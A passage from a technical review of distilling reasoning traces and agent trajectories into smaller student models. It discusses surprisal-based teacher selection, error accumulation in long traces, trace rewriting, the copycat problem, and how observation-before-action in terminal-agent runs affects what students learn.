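If very surprising traces are hard to learn and unsurprising ones teach nothing, the best traces should lie in between. Yang and colleagues, who paired 11 teachers with 5 students, turned this idea into a measure called the Rank-Surprisal Ratio. A token's surprisal is its negative log-probability, the same quantity as in the loss. Its rank is its place in the student's order of preference, so the token the student thinks most likely has rank 1. For a trace **x** with tokens *t*ₖ,

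$$\text{RSR}(\mathbf{x}) = \frac{\sum_k \min(\text{Rank}(t_k),\, r_{\max})}{\sum_k \text{Surprisal}(t_k)}$$

The cap *r*ₘₐₓ, set at 100, stops a few very obscure tokens from dominating the sum. A low ratio is good, for reasons illustrated by an example with three invented tokens.

| Token | Probability | Surprisal | Rank | Rank ÷ surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The student's first choice | 0.9 | 0.11 | 1 | 9.5 |
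| Its third choice | 0.05 | 3.0 | 3 | 1.0 |
| A token it hardly considers | 0.0005 | 7.6 | 60 | 7.9 |

The third choice does best because the student would rarely write it but already treats it as a serious option.

Yang and colleagues ranked the 11 teachers by this ratio and compared the order with how well each student did after training. The average correlation was 0.86, where 1 is a perfect match. The next best measure, a quality score based on word frequencies, reached 0.65. Average rank alone reached 0.59 and average surprisal 0.49. Surprisal does poorly because students learn less from traces when it is either too low or too high. Qwen2.5-7B scored 47.6% after training on traces from Magistral-Small, which had an average surprisal of 0.55, 52.0% with those from Qwen-3-8B, at 0.65, and 42.7% with those from GPT-OSS-20B, at 1.36.

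The correlation of 0.86 is probably somewhat inflated, because it is based on eleven teachers and the cap of 100 gave a higher correlation on these data than a cap of 50 (0.70) or 500 (0.82). A selection experiment provides stronger evidence. The researchers used each measure in turn to choose one of 33 available traces for each of 5,000 problems, then trained the students on the chosen traces. Qwen2.5-3B reached 34.8% with traces chosen by the ratio, 32.8% with the best rival measure and 27.9% with random choice. The ratio gave the best results for all five students, and for four of them its traces worked better than those of the best single teacher.

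These results show no problem specific to small students. The ratio predicted scores equally well for the 3B and 14B students, with a correlation of 0.85 for both. The 14B student also did worse with a poorly matched teacher. It scored 66.7% when taught by GPT-OSS-120B, which itself scored 88.3%, but 77.4% when taught by the slightly weaker QwQ-32B. *Hint Tuning* (2026), whose experiments include 7B and 14B models, likewise found that a model did markedly better with traces it had written itself than with DeepSeek-R1's. But Yang's smallest student had 3 billion parameters, so the study can't rule out an additional problem in smaller models.

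### Length and accumulated error

A long solution gives the student more chances to make a mistake, just as a long task does for an agent. On this account, the student learns to write long solutions before it can reason reliably through them.

*Through the Valley* (Luo et al.), in which student models got worse after training on a few thousand long solutions, tested both halves of this account. It first measured how often Qwen students reflected on their own work, using a keyword search and a second model as judge. The share of answers with reflection rose from under 5% to about 75% after the first 8,000 training examples. In the 1.5B and 3B students, answers with reflection were about 2,000 tokens longer than those without.

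The researchers then wrote 400 arithmetic problems with 5 to 15 operations each. The numbers ran from 1 to 100 and every intermediate result was a whole number, so the problems required only basic arithmetic. After training on 8,000 long solutions, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on these problems fell by 30%, while its answers grew from about 600 tokens to 3,600. Accuracy gradually recovered with more training data. A student trained on 8,000 examples would write "wait", restate an equation and then make a similar mistake, while one trained on 64,000 checked its work more effectively.

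This fits the account, but training changed both the length of the students' answers and their skill, so we can't tell from the experiment how much of the loss came from length. A more direct test would be to make the trained student answer briefly. If its accuracy stayed low, length would not be the main cause.

Errors don't always accumulate at a steady rate, either. In *LongProc* (2025), models' accuracy on long outputs generally fell faster than a constant error rate would predict. One reason may be that earlier errors lead to more errors. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) placed mistakes in a model's record of its own earlier answers, and the model then made more mistakes. The versions of Qwen3 that reason before answering did not have this weakness, which suggests that a model can learn to resist it.

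Many failures also come from repetition rather than a wrong step. In *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025), repetition caused over 60% of the wrong answers from a 1.5B student trained on long DeepSeek traces.

The student's size matters more clearly for this explanation than for the others. After training on 32,000 examples, the 14B student in *Through the Valley* scored 66% with answers of about 4,000 tokens, and the 7B student scored 53% with answers of about 5,000. More data undid the damage for most students, but not for the smallest.

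A developer can shorten the reasoning between an agent's actions but can't reduce the number of actions a task requires. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* points out that a student model's early errors can also take it further and further from the situations it trained on.

### Failed and missing steps

Training rewards reasoning models for finding answers but not for explaining them well. Their solutions often include attempts they later abandon. A student trained on such a solution learns to write both the abandoned attempt and the successful one, because the loss weights both equally.

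*From Solver Trajectories to Teaching Trajectories* (Luo, Mao and colleagues, 2026) compared two sets of 10,000 solutions by a teacher model, DeepSeek-R1. Every solution in one set contained at least one failed step, meaning a step on a path the teacher abandoned, while the other set had none that a judging model could detect. Three student models were trained on each set under the same settings. The set without failed steps generally led to higher accuracy and shorter answers, both in mathematics and on ARC-Challenge, a test of science questions. However, that set may also have contained easier problems, since the teacher is less likely to need several attempts at those.

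Their later experiments hint that failed steps alone do limited damage. The researchers started with 30,000 solutions, of which 8,819 contained failed steps. They tried dropping those 8,819, replacing them with clean solutions by the same teacher, and having another model rewrite them. The table gives the scores of Qwen2.5-7B, with general ability measured on ARC-Challenge and the non-mathematical part of MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge.

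| Training data | Mathematics | General ability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.69 | 69.95 |
| Original solutions | 51.80 | 56.34 |
| Solutions with failed steps dropped | 50.93 | 56.44 |
| Solutions with failed steps replaced | 52.74 | 57.55 |
| Solutions with failed steps rewritten | 54.22 | 71.07 |

Replacement raised mathematics scores by less than a point, and scores from repeated runs on the original solutions had a standard deviation of 0.64. Rewriting raised scores much more, particularly for general ability, so it must have changed something besides the failed steps.

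The rewriting method is called Cognition-Aligned Reasoning Distillation, or CARD. A rewriting model produces several versions of a solution and learns by trial and error from the reward

$$R = \mathbb{1}[\text{no failed steps}] \cdot \mathbb{1}[\text{no leak}] \cdot \left(\lambda_1 s_{\text{fit}} + \lambda_2 s_{\text{answer}}\right)$$

The two bracketed conditions each equal 1 or 0, so a version that fails either gets no reward. A leak is a remark that reveals the rewriting, such as a mention of the original solution. The term *s*_fit is high when the student, without seeing the original, would predict the rewritten reasoning much as the rewriter does. The term *s*_answer is high when the rewritten reasoning leads the student towards the same answer as the original did. The λs are weights.

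CARD beat training on the original solutions by 2.4 to 2.5 points in mathematics for all three students, from Llama-3.2-1B to Qwen2.5-7B. The gains in general ability were 3.5 points for the 1B student, 1.4 for the 3B and 14.7 for the 7B. The 7B student's gains stayed close to these values over three training runs.

A simpler method achieved most of the gain in general ability. The researchers replaced the same 8,819 solutions with ones the rewriter wrote before its special training. For the Qwen student, that rewriter was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, apparently the student itself. General ability came to 70.50, almost as high as with CARD, while mathematics stayed at 51.45. Familiar text in less than a third of the examples seems to have been enough to preserve the student's existing abilities. The extra 2.8 points in mathematics needed the teacher's reasoning in a form closer to the student's own.

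CARD's rewrites also helped students other than the one they were made for. A Llama 3B student scored 33.02 in mathematics after training on solutions that a rewriter had learned to fit to Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 33.92 using solutions fitted to itself and 31.45 using the originals. By contrast, Kim and colleagues found that their jointly written traces helped only the intended model. Perhaps this is because a clearer explanation helps many students, whereas token probabilities differ between students.

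Removing steps can itself cause harm. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) reports failed attempts to train students on compressed traces. Compression sometimes removed useful self-corrections along with the detours, so later steps relied on missing information. Luo, Mao and colleagues saw something similar when they deleted the least important 30% of tokens from the solutions with failed steps. The 3B and 7B students did worse in mathematics when trained on the shortened solutions than on the originals, though the 1B student did slightly better.

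There is also some doubt about how much the logic of a trace matters. In *Beyond Semantics* (2025), models trained from scratch on traces with steps unrelated to the problem performed about as well as models trained on correct traces. The result may not apply to students that already reason in language, but it does show that better scores after training are weak evidence that a student has followed the argument.

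Deleting failed steps is harder to justify for agents than in mathematics, where an abandoned calculation leaves only text behind. An agent's wrong click changes the page, and the agent has to learn to fix it.

### Moving away from a good start

A student might also get worse simply because training changes it too much, as Kajitsuka and colleagues' results on update counts suggest. Qwen2.5-7B's general scores fit this explanation well. Training it on DeepSeek-R1's mathematics output raised its mathematics score by 3 points but lowered its ARC-Challenge score from 87 to 67.

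Small models can also lose the ability to reason. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) fine-tuned four small reasoning models on ordinary questions and answers without reasoning, and found that explicit reasoning can largely disappear while the model still looks sound on a test that scores only the answers. A developer who trained an agent on safe commands without the reasoning behind them might run a similar risk.

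Kim and colleagues found that even traces written to suit the student can make it worse. They repeated their method for three rounds, each time using the newly trained student to help write the next set of traces, and the student's performance fell substantially. They suggest that each round narrowed the student's reasoning and moved it further from its original state.

But the number of updates can't be the whole explanation. In *Through the Valley*, training on more examples meant many more updates, and the students' mathematics improved after the initial drop. The direction of the updates must matter too. A student that keeps training on the same narrow set of examples may keep getting worse, while one that sees enough varied examples can learn a new skill that makes up for the loss. Those experiments measured only mathematics, so they don't show whether other abilities recovered.

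### The student's size and its fit with the teacher

Accumulated error is the explanation most closely tied to model size. A smaller model makes more mistakes per step and needs more examples before its checking becomes useful, if it ever does. A developer can shorten the reasoning, use a much larger training set or choose a larger student.

Improbable tokens and the balance of novelty and familiarity are problems of fit between a particular teacher and student. Kim and colleagues describe improbable tokens as exceeding a small model's capacity, but their evidence is mostly about fit, since traces tailored to the 0.6B student did not help larger Qwen models. Using a larger student therefore won't necessarily solve the problem, but rewriting the trace in the student's own style might help at any size. The damage from moving away from a good start depends on both fit and how much the student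 could already do. It is less clear whether the difficulty with failed steps comes from fit or capacity, because CARD helped the 1B and 7B students about equally in mathematics but also changed the wording.

A developer can estimate fit before training. Computing Yang's ratio takes one pass of the student over each trace, and the ratio predicted the students' scores as well from 200 traces per teacher as from the full 5,000. For safety corrections, the developer would need to calculate the ratio separately for the reasoning and for the corrected command, because an average over the whole trace could look ideal even if the student assigned almost no probability to the warning.

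## What does a student copy from a trace it cannot fully reproduce?

A student that can't reproduce a whole trace still learns to imitate the parts it can. Most of a trace is wording and format, so a student can predict an example very well on average across its tokens without learning the decision the example was meant to teach.

### One token in two thousand

Suppose a corrected trajectory has 2,000 tokens, and a single token determines whether the agent warns the user or goes ahead. (In a real trace the decision may spread over several tokens, but the first one at which the two courses part carries much of it.) If the student gives this token a probability of one half, the loss there, in units called nats, is

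$$-\ln 0.5 \approx 0.69, \qquad \frac{0.69}{2000} \approx 0.00035 \text{ per token}$$

If the student predicts the other 1,999 tokens almost perfectly but gives the correct decision a probability of only 0.5, its average loss is still very low. Learning the decision completely would lower that average by only 0.00035. Raising the probability of each of the other tokens by 0.035%, for example from 0.9000 to 0.9003, would reduce it equally.

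Training can still teach the decision. The slope of the loss is 0.5 at the decision token, compared with 0.1 at a token to which the student already assigns probability 0.9, and the decision's relative influence grows as the student learns the other tokens. Once those have all reached a probability of 0.999, their slopes add up to about 2, and the decision accounts for a fifth of the total. Repeated examples also help, because the phrasing varies between them while the decision pushes the student in the same direction each time.

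The examples determine what a student learns from the repetition. If every trajectory contains a warning, the student may learn to always warn. If half of the trajectories rightly go ahead, and only the address distinguishes them from the rest, a student that ignores the address can't do better than chance at predicting when to warn. To lower its loss further, it has to learn which addresses call for a warning.

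Researchers who train self-driving cars on recordings of expert drivers ran into this problem earlier. *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes an expert who waits at a red light and pulls away when it turns green. A model that repeats the previous action matches the expert at every moment except the one when the expert pulls away. On the road it would never move, because it would keep repeating its own previous action, which was to wait. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) had already named this the copycat problem.

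Wen and colleagues give a rough condition for when a model learns to be a copycat. If the expert changes action in a fraction ε of the frames, and a copycat's error is 1 in those frames and 0 elsewhere, its average error is ε. Training then favors the copycat whenever the best driver the model could learn would have an average error above ε. For example, it favors the copycat if the expert changes action in 1% of frames and the best driver's average error is 2%. *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (2022) points out that a copycat's loss is also low on held-out recordings, so the fault shows only when the model drives. For the same reason, a developer has to run a safety-trained agent to find out whether it warns.

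The training data of language-model agents has a similar imbalance. In *Disentangling Reasoning Tokens and Boilerplate Tokens For Language Model Fine-tuning*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried to separate stock phrases, such as "Based on the user's request", from tokens that depend on the task. They took 1% of the examples, shuffled the answers so that they no longer matched the requests, and trained a model on these mismatched pairs. The model could learn only what fits any request, so the researchers counted a token as boilerplate if it became easier to predict after this training.

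They then trained agents with extra weight on whichever group of tokens had the higher loss, usually the task-specific one. An 8B Llama model trained this way averaged 59.3 over four tool-use benchmarks, compared with 52.5 after ordinary fine-tuning. About half of the gain came from Nexus, a benchmark unlike the training data, where the score rose from 14.0 to 27.8.

The shuffling test would probably class a safety warning as boilerplate if every corrected trajectory contained the same one, because the warning would then fit any request. That classification would be correct, since the warning in such a dataset doesn't depend on the address.

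### Locating the thinking style in the weights

You can't always tell what a student has learned from its answers. When a teacher reflects less, its solutions also get shorter, and its students show both changes. *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* therefore looks at the students' weights.

The researchers made a series of teachers by blending the weights of a reasoning model, θ_R, with those of a short-answer model, θ_I:

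$$\theta_T(\lambda) = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_R + \lambda\,\theta_I$$

The experiments used six values of λ, from 0 (pure reasoning model) to 1 (pure short-answer model), for each of three pairs of models, with 1.5, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The students were Qwen2.5-0.5B, Llama-3.2-1B and OLMo-2-1B, giving nine teacher-student combinations and, with six values of λ for each, 54 data points. For each pair, the students trained only on mathematics problems that the teacher had solved at every λ, which left between about 1,000 and 2,300 problems.

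The teachers stopped producing marked thinking passages abruptly as λ increased. In the 1.5B pair, 91% of answers contained such a passage at λ = 0.2, and none did at λ = 0.4.

The students trained with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and stores the changes in small added matrices. In this experiment the change to each layer had only 16 directions, so the researchers could compare two students by measuring how far their directions overlapped. Students whose teachers still wrote out their thinking had between 5 and 8 of the 16 in common. Writing *V* for these shared directions and Δ*W* for the change to a layer, the part of the change that lies along them is *VV*ᵀΔ*W*. The researchers removed this part from students of the pure reasoning model, and grafted it into students of the short-answer model:

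$$\text{removal: } \Delta W_{\text{long}} - VV^\top \Delta W_{\text{long}}, \qquad \text{graft: } \Delta W_{\text{short}} + \beta\, VV^\top \Delta W_{\text{long}}$$

Removal cut the average frequency of reflective markers such as "wait" and "hmm" from 22.0 to 0.6 per 1,000 words across the nine combinations. Average answer length fell from 4,820 tokens to 1,075, and average accuracy on 200 MATH problems rose from 13.9% to 24.7%. Shorter answers alone don't explain the improvement. When the researchers cut off the original answers at the same length and had the student give its result, accuracy was only 16.0%.

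Grafting at normal weight (β = 1) had little effect with two of the three teacher pairs. At double weight, it brought reflective markers back into the first 300 words in every combination, but the students finished an average of 4.6% of their answers, down from between 78% and 96% before the graft. Their openings contained more hesitation words than those of students trained on the reasoning model itself (15.6 per 1,000 words against 9.9), but half as many checking words (1.1 against 2.2).

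In one example, a grafted student has to count the divisors of 196. It restates the question, writes "Hmm", and later writes that 196 is 2² × 49² and that this equals 4 × 2001. It then repeats this until it runs out of tokens. The researchers chose the example by a rule that required the graft to fail, so it doesn't show how common this behaviour is.

### Controls that weaken the claim

It would be easy to conclude that the researchers had found the one place where thinking is stored. Their controls don't support that. They also removed other parts of the students' updates, with these effects on the markers:

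| Part removed | Markers left, 1.5B teacher (%) | 4B teacher (%) | 8B teacher (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared directions | 3.3 | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| Random directions within the update | 29 | 4 | 24 |
| Strongest directions | 28 | 6 | 11 |
| Directions outside the shared part | 68 | 51 | 118 |

With the 4B teacher, removing random directions of the same total strength worked nearly as well as removing the shared ones. If a student mostly learned the thinking style, removing any large piece of the update will weaken that style. Removing the shared part clearly had more effect than removing the strongest directions with the 1.5B teacher and for the Qwen student of the 8B teacher, but not reliably elsewhere. The last row is a weaker comparison than it looks, because for two of the OLMo students only about half as much of the update was removed.

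The grafts have a similar problem. Grafting the whole update at the same strength also brought early markers back in eight of nine combinations, and gave higher accuracy in all nine. The students that supplied the grafts completed only 37% of their answers on average, so the grafted students got some of their failure to finish from them. The researchers also decided to count markers in the first 300 words only after they had seen the grafted students loop.

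Removal also did not make the students better than they were before training. They scored below the untrained students at 41 of the 54 points, including six of the nine where the teacher gave only short answers. The untrained students averaged 26.9%, and no edit beat that average. With the two larger teachers, removal brought accuracy to within 1.3 percentage points of the untrained student's, so it may have done little more than undo the training.

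There is one hint that the shared directions follow the format of thinking rather than its length. Between λ = 0 and 0.2, the 1.5B teacher's solutions halved in length but nearly all kept their thinking passage, and its students kept 50 to 58% of the shared part. Between 0.2 and 0.4, the solutions shrank by a similar factor but lost the thinking passage, and the students kept only 12 to 19%. This evidence comes from only one teacher, and the researchers chose the measure after seeing the results of their edits.

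The study covers only students of up to a billion parameters, trained with LoRA on mathematics. *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models* (2025) had already found directions specific to distilled models that could steer a model towards overthinking or towards more incisive answers. Together, the two studies make it plausible that a small student can pick up the style of a reasoning model without the ability to finish its reasoning, though they don't show that it picks up only the style.

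### Imitating ChatGPT

Even before reasoning models, researchers suspected that students copy style. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained models of 1.5B to 13B parameters on ChatGPT's answers, mostly from conversations users had posted online. Crowdworkers rated about 70% of the best student's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

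The students learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original LLaMA model also used one 13% of the time, and a student with the most training data did so 81% of the time. A second answer from ChatGPT itself used a list only slightly more often (83%). But on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, the 7B student's score fell from 17 to 10 and the 13B student's from 20 to 15. Raters without expertise or much time could easily miss the errors in a confident, well-organized answer.

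Another of the paper's experiments shows that imitation can transfer more than style, though people often cite the paper as proof that it can't. Training on 6,000 questions and answers similar to the test raised the 7B student to 22 and the 13B student to 27, not far below ChatGPT's 31. A few thousand examples could teach a narrow task but couldn't supply the broad knowledge that ChatGPT had gained from far more text. Warning about a false email address is closer to the narrow task, since a student needs to learn only a few rules about addresses.

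The students also became less toxic as they trained on more of ChatGPT's answers, because they learned to refuse requests in a similar way. Gudibande and colleagues count this as a benefit, but their toxicity score doesn't measure whether the students also refused requests without a reason to.

### Order matters more than vocabulary

A 2025 experiment seemed to support the opposite conclusion. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 long solutions by QwQ-32B-Preview. They then damaged the solutions in various ways and trained the same model again on each version. The scores are averages over four mathematics benchmarks.

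| Training solutions | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 56.7 |
| Correct and unchanged | 66.3 |
| All with wrong final answers | 63.1 |
| Sentences with reflective words removed | 63.0 |
| 70% of digits randomized | 62.0 |
| All digits randomized | 2.7 |
| Reasoning steps shuffled | 56.1 |
| Reasoning steps deleted, final explanation kept | 49.5 |
| Reasoning steps replaced with steps from other problems | 44.5 |

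The researchers conclude that the structure of a demonstration matters more than its content. They use "structure" to mean the logical order of the steps, not the layout or phrasing. Reflective words were almost dispensable, since a student trained without them kept most of its gain. A student trained on traces with two thirds of the reasoning steps deleted used reflective words 45 times as often as before training, but scored only 53.5, below its baseline. A student trained on shuffled steps opened more than 92% of its answers with a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", before there was anything to reconsider.

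The small losses in the table are uncertain because AIME has only 30 problems, and three of those problems account for 2.5 of the 3.2 points lost by training on wrong answers. The effect of shuffling is more certain. On the 500 MATH problems, training on shuffled solutions lowered the student's score from 84.8% to 81.8%, while training on unchanged solutions raised it to 89.2%.

Content matters too, as the collapse with fully randomized digits shows. Randomizing 70% of the digits may have done so little harm because the correct digit remained the most common. If the random digits are spread evenly from 0 to 9, the correct digit appears 37% of the time and each wrong one 7%, so a student that learns these frequencies will still rank the correct digit first. When every digit is randomized, all ten are equally likely. Random errors in training data can cancel out in this way, unlike an error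 that recurs in every example.

The student in these tests was also large and already good at mathematics. It could do the arithmetic, so the demonstrations may mainly have shown it how to organize a long solution. A smaller student might need to learn the individual steps as well.

Later experiments found that smaller students can still learn from traces that contain some errors. *Shape of Thought* (2025) trained models of 1.5B to 9B parameters on stronger models' traces that all ended in wrong answers, and the smaller models' reasoning still improved. The paper suggests this happened because many of the steps were sound and because language models learn more easily from text written by another language model. In *Style over Substance* (2025), Lippmann and Yang report comparable performance even when some of the stylistic patterns in the training traces led to wrong answers.

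A higher score doesn't always mean better reasoning, though. In *The Emperor’s New Reasoning*, Yang, Huang and colleagues found that small models could improve at mathematics after training on ten examples, even if the answers were wrong or the text was garbled, as long as the format was correct. Ten garbled examples can teach a model to lay out its answer the way the test expects, but they can't teach it much mathematics.

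### When copied form is useful

Copying the form of a teacher's reasoning can help a student that has the skill to carry it out. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) compares a distilled model with DAPO-32B, which learned by trial and error without a teacher's traces. The distilled model often wrote "wait" and "maybe", while DAPO-32B almost never did. The paper links these words to the distilled model's tendency to try another approach, so its "wait" apparently marked a real change of direction.

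Smaller models can use the same words without actually reflecting. *Marco-o1 v2* (2025) describes distilled models that mechanically copy a large model's reflection and repeat themselves without answering. One of its examples is a request to hint at a computer science degree without using the word "computer" or "science", which isn't even a reasoning problem.

A student can also reflect at the wrong times. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026) compares how much models write on a problem with how long people take to solve it. The correlation was 0.64 for the teachers, but it broke down in students trained on their traces. The students had learned to write at length without learning which problems needed it, much as an agent might learn to give warnings without learning when they are needed.

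The student's ability may matter here too. Before training, Li and Cao's 32B student wrote about 700 tokens per answer on the MATH problems and about 800 on the much harder AIME. After training, it wrote about 4,000 and 15,900. Some of the extra text may have come from failed attempts, but the student did at least adjust the length of its answers to the difficulty of the problems.

Training on traces can improve a model's answers even when the model can't reproduce the traces faithfully. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) trained a model on correct traces for grade-school mathematics and checked every step it wrote. Among its correct answers, 0.5% came with an invalid trace on problems with 15 operations, and 31.6% did on problems with 23. Training on traces still improved accuracy on problems longer than those in the training data. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking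 Traces!* (2025) describes similar results for Llama and Qwen models that learned to answer questions. A developer therefore can't confirm that an agent has understood a safety rule by reading the explanation it gives before a warning.

Copying a trace's form can help a student, harm it or have no effect, depending on whether the form includes a procedure the student can follow. Reflective words did not help the 32B student when the steps around them were missing. In the smallest students, these words appeared alongside loops that took up the whole answer. A sound order of steps helped even when many of the numbers were wrong.

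In the Harbour Foods example, a correction could begin with "Wait, let me double-check this" and go straight to the warning. A weak student could copy that sentence and learn nothing about addresses. A better correction would read the address, compare its ending with those that no real mailbox can have, and then choose between warning and saving. The student could follow the same steps with a genuine address and decide to save. An agent also has to find the relevant facts, so the habit of inspecting a page or file before changing it may be worth copying even if the student doesn't yet know everything to look for.

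## Do the strongest agents write the best training trajectories?

The model that completes the most tasks is not always the best teacher for an agent. Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?*, compared four teachers and found that the one with the highest score produced the weakest students, while the one with the lowest score produced the strongest. Developers often choose a teacher by how many tasks it completes. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026), for example, prefers DeepSeek-V4-Pro to GLM-5.2 partly because DeepSeek-V4-Pro completed more of a sample of 100 tasks.

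### Four teachers on the same tasks

A terminal agent works by typing commands to a computer and reading what the computer prints. The researchers built training tasks from questions on StackOverflow, a site where programmers ask for help. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 turned each question into a task with its own files, reference solution and automatic tests. The researchers ran every solution in an isolated environment and kept the 15,389 of 36,846 tasks whose solutions passed.

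All four teachers used the same harness, Terminus-2, which offers a single terminal and no special tools. At each turn the agent writes an analysis, a plan and one or more commands. The researchers used about 8,100 tasks that all four teachers had solved, so every student trained on the same tasks and only on successful runs. They tested the students, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks written by people, and averaged the scores over three trials. Before training, the 8B model scored 2.5% and the 32B model 3.4%.

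| Teacher | Teacher's own score (%) | Turns per training run | 8B student (%) | 32B student (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.4 | 3.8 | 5.6 | 15.5 |
| GLM-5 | 56.2 | 5.4 | 8.6 | 19.5 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 52.5 | 6.7 | 8.6 | 17.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 39.3 | 7.3 | 10.5 | 20.6 |

Some of these differences could be due to chance. Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenThoughts-Agent*, also tested 32B students three times on this benchmark, and the students' scores of just over 20% had standard errors of 1.3 to 1.7 points. With errors that large, two 32B students need to differ by about 4 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The gap between Claude's and DeepSeek's students is larger than that at both sizes, but the gap between GLM-5's and DeepSeek's 32B students is only 1.1 points.

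The learnability gap in mathematics doesn't explain this result. Small students did better with short, simple mathematical traces, but Claude, the worst teacher here, wrote the shortest runs, about half as long as DeepSeek's. Student size doesn't explain it either, since Claude comes last and DeepSeek first for both students. The two teachers are about 5 points apart each time, though the difference is proportionally larger for the 8B student. A much smaller terminal agent might still behave differently, because both students are bigger than the models that struggled with long mathematical traces, which had at most 3 billion parameters.

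The tasks may have put Claude at a disadvantage as a teacher. Claude wrote the files and tests, so it could probably guess a file's contents more often than the other models could. The matched set also left out every task that DeepSeek had failed. A strong agent has little need to show careful work on easy, familiar tasks.

### Looking before acting

Yang, Tao and colleagues think the difference comes from how the teachers use the terminal. DeepSeek often lists a folder or reads a file before changing anything, then checks the result. Claude more often goes straight to a few edits. Its guess about a file may be right, but the trajectory shows only the edit, and a weaker student that copies this approach will act on worse guesses. The researchers call the more useful kind of example environment-grounded supervision, because the trajectory shows how the agent gets the information it needs.

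They measure one part of this with the Targeted Observation Ratio (TOR). It divides commands into observations, which only look at something, and actions, which change or run something. If 𝒜 is the set of actions in a run and 𝒪 the set of observations, then

$$\text{TOR} = \frac{\left|\{a \in \mathcal{A} : \exists\, o \in \mathcal{O},\; o \prec a \text{ and } \text{align}(o,a)\}\right|}{|\mathcal{A}|}$$

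The symbol ≺ means that the observation came before the action, and align(*o*, *a*) means that the observation concerned the same file or folder as the action, or a folder containing it. The ratio is therefore the share of actions that followed at least one such observation.

Take an invented run in which an agent has to repair a program that writes reports.

| Step | Command | Kind | Earlier look at the same place? |
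|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read /app/config.yaml | Observation | – |
| 2 | Edit /app/config.yaml | Action | Yes, at step 1 |
| 3 | Create the folder /data/logs | Action | No |
| 4 | Run /app/report.py | Action | No |
| 5 | Read /data/logs/report.txt | Observation | – |
| 6 | Delete /data/old_report.txt | Action | No |

One of the four actions has support, so the ratio is 25%. If the agent had listed the contents of /data before step 3, that command would have supported both the new folder and the deletion, and the ratio would have been 75%. Step 5 is a sensible check on whether the program worked, but it doesn't raise the ratio because no later action concerns that file.

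This limitation matters because DeepSeek often checks after acting. In 48% of its turns that combined observations with actions, the observation came only after the action, and in 30% it came only before. The researchers acknowledge that the ratio also can't show whether an observation was necessary or whether the agent drew the right conclusion from it.

The four teachers' ratios were 2.5% for Claude, 6.5% for Qwen3.5-Plus, 7.3% for GLM-5 and 13.4% for DeepSeek. Even DeepSeek had looked in the right place before only about one in seven of its actions. The order matches that of the 32B students exactly, but with four teachers a match would occur by chance one time in 24. Ranking the teachers by run length gives almost the same order, so the researchers needed other experiments to separate the effects of the two.

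### Longer runs and recovery from errors

Students scored slightly lower when trained on DeepSeek's longest successful runs than on its shortest. Longer runs contain more mistakes, so they could give a student more chances to learn from the teacher's recoveries. The researchers had DeepSeek attempt 1,100 hard tasks five times each, then trained students on either the shortest or the longest successful runs from the same tasks. The shortest runs averaged 8.9 turns and the longest 12.2, and the longest had about one more error turn. The 8B student scored 6.0% with the shortest runs and 5.2% with the longest, and the 32B student scored 13.9% and 12.7%.

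These differences are too small to show that long runs do harm, but they suggest that extra turns aren't helpful in themselves. They don't rule out that some runs are too short, because even the "shortest" runs here were more than twice as long as Claude's average. Raoof and colleagues compared three ways of filtering trajectories for an 8B student and got the best scores by dropping every run with fewer than five turns, a rule that would probably remove most of Claude's. The benefit remained when they trained on the same number of tokens.

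Yang, Tao and colleagues also looked at 1,700 tasks on which none of the four teachers had triggered an error message. Students trained on DeepSeek's trajectories still scored highest, at 7.9% for the 8B student and 19.1% for the 32B student, compared with 3.7% and 10.5% for those trained on Claude's. This rules out recovery after an error message as the explanation for DeepSeek's lead, but not recovery from other mistakes.

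This smaller set contains about a fifth of the original runs. With DeepSeek as teacher, the 32B student lost only 1.5 points from the cut, compared with 4 to 6 points with each of the other teachers. The researchers attribute this to the consistency of DeepSeek's behaviour. But the 8B student lost about as much with DeepSeek as with GLM-5 or Qwen3.5-Plus.

### Leaving the checks out of training

A more direct test keeps DeepSeek's checks in the trajectory but doesn't train the student to write them. The researchers excluded from the loss every turn that contained only observations. Those turns and the terminal's replies stayed in the history, so the student could still read what the teacher had found.

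The 8B student's score fell from 10.5% to 3.8%, and the 32B student's from 20.6% to 13.8%. Both scored below the students trained on Claude's runs. So a student has to learn to make the teacher's checks itself, not just see their results, because at test time nobody else will put that information into its history.

The drop probably overstates the value of the checks. Masking removed about 40% of the turns from the loss, so the student had much less to train on. The student also learned to act as though someone else had already made the checks, which is worse than never having seen them.

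Another experiment controlled for the amount of training by masking equal numbers of turns. The researchers masked half of the turns with targeted observations, those about the same place as a later action, and compared this with masking other observation turns. The 32B student scored 19.7% with untargeted turns masked, 19.1% with randomly selected observation turns masked, and about 17.5% with targeted turns masked (the paper gives both 17.2% and 17.6%). This order matches the theory, but a gap of about 2 points could be due to chance. Some masked turns also contained actions, which the researchers could not separate from the observations.

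### Choosing runs with more checks, and asking for them

Whether the ratio can pick out good training data matters more to a developer. The researchers selected two sets of runs from DeepSeek's successful attempts at the hard tasks, one with high ratios and one with low ratios, both covering the same 1,100 tasks.

| Runs selected | TOR (%) | 8B student (%) | 32B student (%) |
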